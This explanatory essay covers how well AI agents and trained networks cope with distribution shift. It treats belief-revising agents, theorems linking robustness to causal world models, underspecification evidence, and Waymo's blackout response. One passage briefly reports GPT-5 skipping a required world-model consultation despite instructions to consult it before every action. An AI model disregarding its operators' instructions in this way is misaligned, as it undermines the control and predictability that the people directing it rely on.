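The levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game share their mechanics, so what an agent learns early usually stays true. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a world where a learned rule becomes false without any announcement. In MiniGrid, a simple grid environment, the agent has 24 steps to unlock a door, enter the next room and lift a box. There are three keys, and the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key opens the door in episodes 1 to 20, and only the green key opens it in episodes 21 to 40.

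The two main versions each add another hidden rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, the key unlocks the door but doesn't open it, and the agent has to operate the door again with empty hands. Language models don't predict either rule. In its first episode, one agent tried the red key and then the others, opened the door at its fourteenth step, and then failed to lift the box three times because the door was still open.

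EvoBelief leaves the language model's weights unchanged and stores what it learns as beliefs in separate software. Each belief has the form *C* ∧ *A* ⇒ *Y*, meaning that under condition *C*, action *A* has the observable result *Y*. For example, if the door is locked and the agent holds the blue key, operating the door opens it.

Before every action, the language model predicts the result. If the prediction fails, or if an unknown fact would change the next decision, the system forms one or more hypotheses. It tests them during ordinary play or by running an experiment, which uses some of the 24 steps. The system decides in advance which results would count for or against each hypothesis. It can use a hypothesis in planning only after independent support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects, and the event that suggested the hypothesis can't confirm it on its own. When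 the system finds counterexamples to a rule, it narrows the rule to the conditions where it still has support. If repeated counterexamples leave the rule with no support, the system retires it.

In one run, an experiment in episode 5 supported the rule that operating the door with the blue key opens it. The rule did not account for whether the door was already open, so it soon failed and the system retired it. A more precise rule replaced it in episode 6 and worked until episode 20. After the switch, the new rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system discarded the old evidence and began to experiment again. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and by episode 26 it had a rule for the green key.

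### What the 69.6% and the 1.3% compare

On three random seeds not used during development, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of 240 episodes. The comparison agent, the Frozen World Model, succeeded in three (1.3%). It used the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose actions and predict results, but no learned rule could change its predictions or plans.

| Test | Agent | Before the switch | After the switch |
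|---|---|---|---|
| Two main versions | Frozen World Model | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Two main versions | EvoBelief | 63.3 | 75.8 |
| Key switch only | Frozen World Model | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Key switch only | EvoBelief | 83.3 | 78.3 |

The frozen agent was already failing before the switch. It solved 2.5% of episodes, so the switch could hardly lower its success rate. Most of the difference therefore comes from the additional hidden rules, which EvoBelief could learn and the frozen agent could not.

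The last two rows come from an easier version without those additional rules. Here the frozen agent solved about half of the episodes, and the switch did not hurt it because it had never learned to prefer the blue key. EvoBelief led by 35 points before the switch and 28 after it, so its advantage doesn't depend on comparison with an agent that can't solve the task. But this comparison doesn't isolate the response to change either. That would require an agent that learns rules in the same way but never retires them. Wang and colleagues tested the system with several other parts removed, but not without rule retirement.

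Their tests show that experiments are essential, since without experiments success on the development seeds fell from 79.2% to 0.4% because the important rules never gained enough support. In another variant, the system learned and tested rules as usual but never carried out a plan based on them. It still succeeded in 57.1% of episodes, while the full system succeeded in 69.6% on the same seeds. The experiments themselves often moved the agent towards the box. In one episode, 12 of the 14 decisions were experimental steps, and the language model's own choice completed the task.

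That variant also improved after the switch, from 50.0% to 64.2%, without acting on any learned plan, so retirement may help mainly by restarting the experiments. Dropping the requirement of independent support made no clear difference (68.3%). Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that the environment is deterministic, so one observation is already reliable. Relying on one observation would do more harm in a noisy environment. If a correct rule fails by chance one time in ten, a system that drops rules after a single failure has an 88% chance of losing it within 20 uses.

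EvoBelief also relies on code written for each environment, which converts observations into candidate rules and chains them into plans. Its result, like PRO-LONG's, therefore reflects the combination of model and software. EvoBelief kept its lead (80.8% to 7.1%) when the colours and rooms were renamed, so the rules it learned did not depend on the usual names.

### Learning during a task and being right the first time

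Some problems have no zero-shot solution. In the Reactor Lab, another of the EvoBelief tests, an agent has to tune a reactor to a frequency that depends on a measured property of a crystal. In one instance the law was *f* = 105.00*t* + 95.96, where *t* is temperature, and in another it was *f* = 108.00*d* + 99.69, where *d* is density. The coefficients differ between instances, so earlier training can't supply them. EvoBelief, running on GPT-5.4, took measurements, tested rival laws on a crystal it had held back, and completed 10 of 12 ordinary instances and 7 of 12 harder ones. In ten further trials, the researchers gave it a law learned elsewhere and barred it from experimenting. It named the right variable each time but never found the coefficients, and it completed none of the trials.

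Success after learning can thus be evidence of an ability that no zero-shot test could detect. It can also rule out the possibility that an agent passes only because the change does not affect what it already does. The fast-road policy, for example, passes a zero-shot test when the street from D to E closes because it never uses that street. An agent that first fails under a new rule and then succeeds has changed its behaviour in response to the rule, whether by improving its model of the environment or by trial and error.

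A zero-shot success shows that the agent acted correctly before it received any feedback, which a score averaged over 40 episodes does not. EvoBelief lost three episodes after the switch in the run described above, but in MiniGrid a lost episode only lowers the score. ARC-AGI-3 penalizes exploration, but it counts a harmless mistake and a mistake that would wreck a real machine as one action each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experiments outside a simulation can be expensive or irreversible, and propose explicit risk limits or human approval for them. Even the best learner has to be right about the unsafe bridge between B and C before crossing it for the first time.

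## Does robustness require a causal model of the environment?

To respond correctly to a change before getting any feedback, an agent has to predict the change's effects from what it already knows. Ordinary observations may not be enough, because different causal structures can produce the same data. A causal model lets the agent predict the results of interventions, which are outside actions that set a variable regardless of what normally determines it.

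### Two explanations for a warning light

Suppose the six-intersection town has a warning light at A. The street from B to C is closed on 10% of days. The light is on during 90% of closures and on 2% of other days. The local radio announces 80% of closures and never gives a false alarm. Two causal models fit these records:

- In the **sensor model**, a closure causes both the light and the announcement.
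- In the **barrier model**, the switch for the light also lowers a barrier that closes the street, and the closure causes the announcement.

With suitable probabilities, the two models give the same frequency for every combination of light, closure and announcement. In both, for example, the street is closed on 83% of the days when the light is on. Their predictions differ once a technician switches on the light by hand.

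| After the technician switches on the light | Sensor model | Barrier model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the street is closed | 10% | 83% |
| Probability of a radio announcement | 8% | 67% |
| Average trip when trying the fast road | 3.3 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Trip by the detour through E | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Trying the fast road takes three minutes if the street is open and six if it is closed. The driver should therefore ignore the technician's light if the sensor model is right, and take the detour if the barrier model is right. The driver can't tell from records of ordinary days which model is right.

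The usual formal version is a causal Bayesian network. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no cycles, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The probability of a full set of values is the product ∏ *P*(*v*ᵢ | pa*ᵢ*), where pa*ᵢ* are the values of variable *i*'s direct causes. Setting a variable by hand removes its factor from the product and leaves the others unchanged. In the sensor model, setting the light by hand removes its dependence on closures, so the light no longer carries any information about the street.

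### What robustness to many shifts requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, and nothing that affects its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) depends on that decision, apart from the utility itself. Classification meets this condition, but most control and reinforcement-learning tasks do not. A single choice of route at A qualifies because it changes neither the light nor the street.
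- The best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment's variables. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything about them.
- The agent has low regret under every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, including those it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant to it. The set also includes hiding some of the agent's inputs, and mixtures that apply one intervention or another with given probabilities.
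- The agent receives a description of each shift, including the probabilities in a mixture, but no further training.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the utility function and the list of variables. Each variable has finitely many values, and the list includes all common causes.

Under these assumptions, an optimal agent's decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for all variables that affect its utility, directly or through the information it receives. The radio announcement is not one of these variables if the driver never hears it. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, and so never changes the best decision.

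If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ, and the recovered model may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret under such shifts.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment by making random decisions. To assess these patients well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

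People often cite the "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, for a similar claim. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, giving the same action in every state.

### How a change of decision reveals a probability

In the proof, an investigator queries the agent by mixing the shift of interest with another shift under which a different decision is best, and looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its decision.

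Suppose the investigator knows the driving times and wants to find *p*, the probability that the street is closed after someone switches on the light by hand. The driver has to choose a route in advance, knowing that the technician will only switch on the light with probability *q*, and will also close the street with probability 1 − *q*. If the technician only switches on the light, trying the fast road saves an average of 5 − (3 + 3*p*) = 2 − 3*p* minutes compared with the detour. If the technician also closes the street, it costs an extra minute. The two routes are equally good when

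*q*(2 − 3*p*) − (1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *p* = 1 − 1/(3*q*).

If an optimal driver takes the detour when *q* is below 0.37 and the fast road when *q* is above 0.37, *p* must be 0.1. The investigator then repeats the test with the light switched off by hand. If *p* is again 0.1, the light has no effect on closures and the barrier model is wrong.

Under the barrier model, *p* would be 0.83 and the driver would take the detour even at *q* = 1. The investigator would then have to mix in a shift that opens the street, and the driver would change routes at *q* = 0.8.

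An imperfect driver gives a less precise estimate of *p*. If *p* is 0.1 and the driver's average regret can be up to 0.1 minutes, the driver can change routes anywhere between *q* = 0.33 and *q* = 0.41, so the estimate can be anything from 0 to 0.18. If the limit on regret is 0.01 minutes, the estimate is between 0.09 and 0.11.

The full proof repeats this step for each variable, starting with those that affect the utility directly and working back through their causes. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered causal models from the agents' decisions.

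Without further assumptions, training on records of ordinary days therefore can't guarantee low regret after the technician intervenes. According to Richens and Everitt, the problem of adapting to shifts contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

Richens and Everitt assume that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment, which is their most restrictive assumption for robots and game agents. They expected that later work could remove it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result for agents whose actions change their surroundings. Their algorithm for extracting the causal model uses optimal policies, and they demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent environments.

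### A transition model from long goals

A later theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Here the agent's actions do change the state. The environment has fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent observes the state fully and never randomises its choices.

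A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching B eventually and then being at C after the next move, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth *n* with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

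|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101. The limit is similar, 0.071, for an agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle goals of depth 1,001, even though this agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error in its estimate can be as large as 0.015 for δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore satisfy the conditions for quite long goals without having learned about an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts.

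The proof again depends on finding the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose delivery vans block the street from B to C at random on 30% of attempts. The driver has to try the street ten times, returning to B after each attempt, and can choose between two goals: reaching C at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. Each goal requires a different first move, so that move shows which goal the driver chose.

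The probability of reaching C at most six times is 35%, and the probability of reaching it at most seven times is 62%. An optimal driver therefore chooses "more than *k*" up to *k* = 6 and "at most *k*" from *k* = 7. This switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. If δ is 0.5, the switch could also come at 6 or 8, which would give estimates of 0.55 or 0.75. More attempts make the estimate more precise but also make the goal deeper.

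### Short-sighted and random agents

The result fails for an agent that pursues only goals it must reach with its next move. If such a driver goes east at A to reach B in one move, this shows that east is at least as likely to work as any other action, but not how likely. East would be optimal whether all four actions led to B with probability 0.9 or all with probability 0.01. Richens and colleagues use this argument to prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from an optimal short-sighted agent's policy.

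*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, but only for δ below 1/2. The van example shows why the limit matters. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*", and then pursues the chosen goal well, succeeds half the time whatever the value of *k*. That is at least half the success rate of any other driver, so the coin-tosser meets the condition for δ = 1/2 on all these goals, even though the choices contain no information about the vans.

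Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partially observable environments, which Richens and colleagues had left open. Another result reduces the number of goals an agent must master. Each goal needs at most two alternative sequences, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

### New goals require less knowledge than new environments

Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose a light turns on each morning at the same time as a road closes. A transition model can record that the two happen together without recording which causes the other. A driver with this model can plan for any destination on ordinary days but may choose the wrong route after a technician switches on the light.

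The 2025 theorem shows that an agent that can achieve many long goals has learned how its present environment works. But success at those goals is not evidence that the agent could predict the effects of an intervention, which limits the theorem's use as an argument about robustness.

### What a failure leaves open

Under both theorems, good performance implies that the agent has a model. An agent without an adequate model must therefore fail on at least one of the required shifts or goals. An agent that fails doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it may still have a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. Similarly, the network trained on random walks in Manhattan had an accurate map in its activations but sometimes lost its position.

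Success under a few shifts doesn't prove much either, as the fast-road policy showed when the street from D to E closed. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't specify how much.

Whether the agent knows about the shift also matters. Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that copes without a description of the shift could also cope with one, by ignoring it, so their conclusion applies in both cases. But sometimes no agent can cope without a description. Suppose the sensor model is correct, the driver sees that the light is on, and nobody mentions the technician. The driver has to make the same choice whether a technician or a sensor switched it on. Taking the detour wastes an average of 1.7 minutes after the technician's visit, and trying the fast road wastes an average of half a minute on ordinary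 days with the light on. Even a driver with a perfect causal model has to accept one of these losses.

The Atari agents in the HackAtari experiments had no input that could describe a change to the game, and the experiments covered only a few variations of each game. The agents' failures are good evidence that they were unreliable, but the theorem doesn't make those failures evidence that the agents had learned nothing about how the games work.

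### A model in the policy and a model in the network

The 2025 theorem shows that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but not that any part of the agent represents them. An enormous table listing the best move for every goal and history would satisfy the conditions, and the extraction algorithm would recover a transition model from it, even though the table never computes the outcome of a move. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

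Whether such a table has a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is now broad enough for researchers to regard policies as implicitly containing world models. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires a simple function that reads the model from a network's activations, and the theorem provides no such function.

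Extracting a model from the policy requires neither the network's weights, which a developer may keep private, nor labelled examples of states. But probes can find knowledge in an agent that performs too badly for the theorem to apply. The policy method also recovers false beliefs if the agent acts on them consistently. If a driver pursues every goal sensibly but wrongly assumes that vans block the street half the time, the algorithm returns a probability near 0.5. An investigator therefore still has to compare the extracted model with the real environment.

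The experiments in the 2025 paper are weaker evidence about hidden models than they may seem. Richens and colleagues built an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the least experienced agents, deeper goals reduced the average error of the extracted probabilities only slightly, from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. The most experienced agents had an average error of 0.031 at depth 600.

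However, these agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but it does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model contain one.

The theorem also gives less guidance on how to build agents than some later work suggests. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that other agents work in, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. Richens and colleagues themselves say that it removes a key motivation for avoiding explicit models. But it applies equally to an agent trained without an explicit model, which would have to acquire the same information if it became general enough. The theorem doesn't show which approach learns more efficiently.

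An agent given a world model may not benefit from it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested vision-language agents that could consult a world model before acting. The agents generally did worse when they were required to consult it than when they could choose whether to. GPT-5 completed some episodes without ever consulting it, despite instructions to do so before every action.

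### Agents that miss the regret condition

Real agents often do well on some goals and fail at others. All the agents in the 2025 experiments failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's error bound gave no guarantee for them. The extraction still worked well, which suggests that low average regret may be enough in practice, at least for planners in a small random environment.

Observing an agent's policy is not always enough to identify every transition in its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent misses the regret condition on a set of goals, one can construct a different model of the environment under which the same policy would meet the condition. For example, if a driver handles the fast road well but performs badly on trips through D, the driver's choices may fit both a town with a street from D to E and a town without one.

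*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds a related limit on predicting an agent's decisions after a shift that is only partly specified. For any set of observed data, the paper constructs two models that both fit. One gives the smallest possible gap between the agent's preferences for two decisions, and the other gives the largest. An observer therefore may not be able to tell from past behaviour which decision the agent will prefer.

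*World Models in Pieces* certifies individual transitions instead of a whole model. It argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at decisive points, such as a bottleneck that every good plan must pass through, and gives error bounds for the transitions there. For example, a driver's reliable choices at one intersection could support conclusions about a street leading from it, while streets elsewhere remained uncertain.

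## What a test score does and does not say about reliability

The theorems on causal models and long goals start from an agent that does well across many shifts or goals. For a real system, the available evidence is usually a score on held-out cases. The argument that such a score can't establish reliability has four premises:

1. A test score estimates how often a system succeeds on cases from the same distribution as the test cases.
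2. Training can produce many different systems with the same score.
3. Systems with the same score can perform very differently on cases from other distributions.
4. The cases a system meets in use come from a different distribution than the test cases.

A test score alone does not establish how often a system will succeed in use, because the cases in use may differ from the test cases. The system may still be reliable, since some systems cope with such a change. Whether the cases differ also depends on the application. A machine that sorts identical bottles under a fixed lamp may run for years without new conditions, and its score is then a good estimate of its reliability.

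### How much the unfamiliar cases matter

Suppose a system succeeds on 99% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases in use, its overall success rate is 0.99(1 − *u*) + 0.10*u*. The rate is 94.6% when 5% of cases are unfamiliar and 72.3% when 30% are. It stays above 95% only if fewer than about 4.5% of cases are unfamiliar.

An in-distribution test measures a world model's success rate only on familiar cases. Suppose that rate is 99%, and a share *u* of the cases in deployment are unfamiliar. If the success rate on unfamiliar cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate lies between 94.05% and 99.05% for *u* = 5%, and between 69.3% and 99.3% for *u* = 30%. The width of this range is always *u*, so testing additional familiar cases doesn't narrow it.

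The score can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A second system that succeeds on 98.5% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones has the lower test score, but it is the better choice when more than 1% of cases are unfamiliar.

The share of unfamiliar cases is hard to estimate. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of case seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 10,000 recorded trips include 200 kinds of situation that occurred only once, about 2% of further trips will involve a new kind of situation. The method works only if further trips come from the same distribution.

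An average over a year also doesn't show when the unfamiliar cases occur. If they make up 5% of trips, they could be one trip in twenty every day, or every trip on 18 days of the year. In the second case, the system succeeds on 99% of trips for most of the year but fails on nine out of ten during those 18 days.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, provide much of the evidence that systems with equal test scores can behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many systems with about the same held-out performance. A good and a bad solution can then fit the data equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the procedure returns. In the usual account of shortcut learning, by contrast, a wrong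 cue improves predictions on the training data. For example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Those marks improved its predictions in training, so every well-trained network should learn to use them.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection *D*. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so the data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 days and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 days both give a rate of 0.2 per day. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = β*D*. The first pair gives a peak of 30% and the second a peak of 4.5%. Because both pairs fit the early data equally well, the forecast depends on where the fitting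 procedure started.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed between copies. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested every copy on distorted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

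| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If accuracy is normally distributed across copies, the best and worst of 50 ResNets should differ by about half a percentage point on the standard images and 11 points on the pixelated ones. Standard accuracy did not help identify which copies did better on distorted images. For every distortion, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two accuracies included zero, though with only 50 copies the study could have missed a modest correlation.

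The seed explains little of the overall fall in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, and even the best of the 50 would probably have misclassified about three quarters of the pixelated images. The standard test therefore missed both a severe weakness that all the copies shared and differences between them.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in other fields. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are closely correlated, so each predictor used a different selection from the correlated groups. The predictors performed similarly on British patients but varied much more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135. In another experiment, ten networks that detect eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test.

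The team also trained 100 versions of the language network BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they relied to very different degrees on gender associations with professions as a shortcut. The correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

These networks are old, and changing the seed reveals only a small part of the range of networks a training procedure could produce. Systems with different designs or training data can differ much more, as the robot policies tested on LIBERO did when the camera moved.

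### When higher scores carry over

Among systems that differ more in quality, a higher test score often predicts better performance after a shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones.

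In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between models' performance on data like their training data and their performance on shifted data. These correlations appeared for everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and a simulated pose-estimation task, and they held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and training times. They were weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a collection of tissue images.

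This is compatible with the results for random seeds, because a correlation depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose accuracy after a shift equals the standard accuracy minus a constant, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the networks' standard accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 10/√(10² + 2.4²), or 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 0.11 points, as the ResNets' did, the correlation is only 0.05. ResNet-50 and BiT fit the broader pattern, since BiT was more accurate on the standard images and on every changed set.

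A buyer choosing between an old network and one that scores much higher can usually trust the test scores. The scores are less useful for choosing between leading systems that score almost the same, and they don't show how accurate a system will be after a shift. BiT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the original test to 72.3% with changed brightness and 46.2% with changed contrast. Each shift has its own line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the shifted data, and fitting that line requires data from the shift.

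*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often pairs of networks agree to predict their accuracy after a shift. This requires less data because agreement can be measured without knowing the right answers. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two ResNets disagreed on 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images, which would have been a warning even without labels. But the method still needs images from the new conditions, which a developer does not have for an unforeseen shift.

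The correlation can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the right answer, accuracy after a shift can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after a shift under these conditions. The reversal may happen because a network uses irrelevant details to fit wrongly labelled examples, which does little harm until the distribution of those details changes. Large data sets often contain wrong labels, so a new data set may not show the strong correlations that Miller and colleagues observed.

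Some scores are less reliable than accuracy when the data changes. Perplexity, a common measure for language models, is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared saved versions of a model from different stages of training. On familiar data, perplexity and task performance correlated at −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant better answers. On unfamiliar data, the version with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

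An overconfident model can have a higher perplexity than a less accurate one. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets 90% right, and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its perplexity is about 2.0, because each wrong answer carries a large penalty. A model that gets only 80% right but gives its answers a probability of 80% has a perplexity of about 1.65. Selecting the model with the lower perplexity would double the number of wrong answers.

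### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A system could avoid many failures by recognising unfamiliar cases and asking for help, but a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee that it can recognise them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image classifiers with a range of methods for detecting images unlike the training data. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of an ordinary ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38). Beyond that level, higher accuracy brought no further improvement, only a decline too small to matter much in practice (−0.08).

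The rise at lower accuracies may not be general. Most of the classifiers in that range were trained on deliberately misleading images, which lowers ordinary accuracy and makes the networks' outputs less useful for detection.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for training methods designed for wrongly labelled data. When half the training labels were noisy, several methods reached nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in how well the resulting networks distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

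### Making the unfamiliar familiar

Developers can also add more varied training data, so that fewer cases in use are unfamiliar. In the earlier mixture, cutting the share of unfamiliar cases from 30% to 15% raises the overall success rate from 72.3% to 85.7%, even if the system gets no better at the unfamiliar cases that remain. The in-distribution test also becomes more informative, because it covers more of the conditions in use.

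Domain randomisation applies this idea to simulated training data. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The scenes were unrealistic, but they varied so much that a real scene could resemble just another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images.

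Randomising a simulator helps with the factors that the designer thinks to vary. A simulator that randomises colour and lighting but never friction gives a robot no experience of a slippery table. Training on a factor may also help less than expected, as Fei and colleagues found when they varied their robot's starting pose. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, so a training set can contain only a small fraction of them, and the system has to generalise to the rest.

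Many researchers have tried to improve generalisation to new domains with special training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven image collections using a common test suite called DomainBed. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and a network trains on some of them and is tested on another. When all the methods were tuned with equal care, ordinary training on the pooled data performed about as well as the best specialised methods.

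This finding supports investing in data instead of complicated training methods, but it does not show that ordinary training is reliable in new domains. It means that the specialised methods of the time offered little more protection than ordinary training in domains the training data did not cover. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that a method needs a rule for choosing its settings without access to the new domain. A researcher who chooses them using results from the test domain has information that a developer would not have before deployment.

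The evidence from larger models is also mixed. BiT was trained on far more images than ResNet-50 and was about twice as accurate on ObjectNet, but it was also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. BiT's copies still varied several times as much on most of the changed images as on the standard ones, and they varied more than the ResNets did on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that underspecification remains a problem even for models trained at this scale. More varied data is probably the most dependable way to improve performance under shift, but each addition needs to be tested separately because it may not help with the changes that matter.

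### People also fail under change

People's performance also depends on familiar conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that 21 of 22 changes to the contrast, orientation or shapes of images had a statistically significant effect on how accurately people recognised them. Perfect robustness is therefore too strict a standard, but this result is not evidence that people are as fragile as networks, because statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect.

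The argument about test scores also applies to people. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, usually on ordinary roads, and cannot infer from this alone how the candidate would cope with a flood. Society accepts the licence partly because the candidate has years of experience with water and many similar people have driven through storms. Nobody can assume that a trained network has equivalent experience, so its developer has to provide evidence beyond the test score.

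Human failures also tend to be less uniform. Drivers will make different decisions at the same strange junction, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so an unfamiliar condition can affect the whole fleet in the same way at the same time.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, and would wait for an answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote worker advises the car but does not take control of it.

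Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in its 30 January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside assistance. After more than 96% of these stops, the car continued by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car really needed help.

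Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if each of the 1,593 long stops happened at a different dark signal, at least three quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. On the company's figures, then, most cars recognised the unusual situation and handled it correctly. These figures exclude waits under two minutes, and nobody outside Waymo appears to have checked the 7,000 crossings.

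The remote-confirmation system failed under the load. Waymo disclosed at a March 2026 hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes one minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits more than four minutes for an assistant. The one-minute figure is invented, but any fixed team has such a limit. Waymo says the same confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

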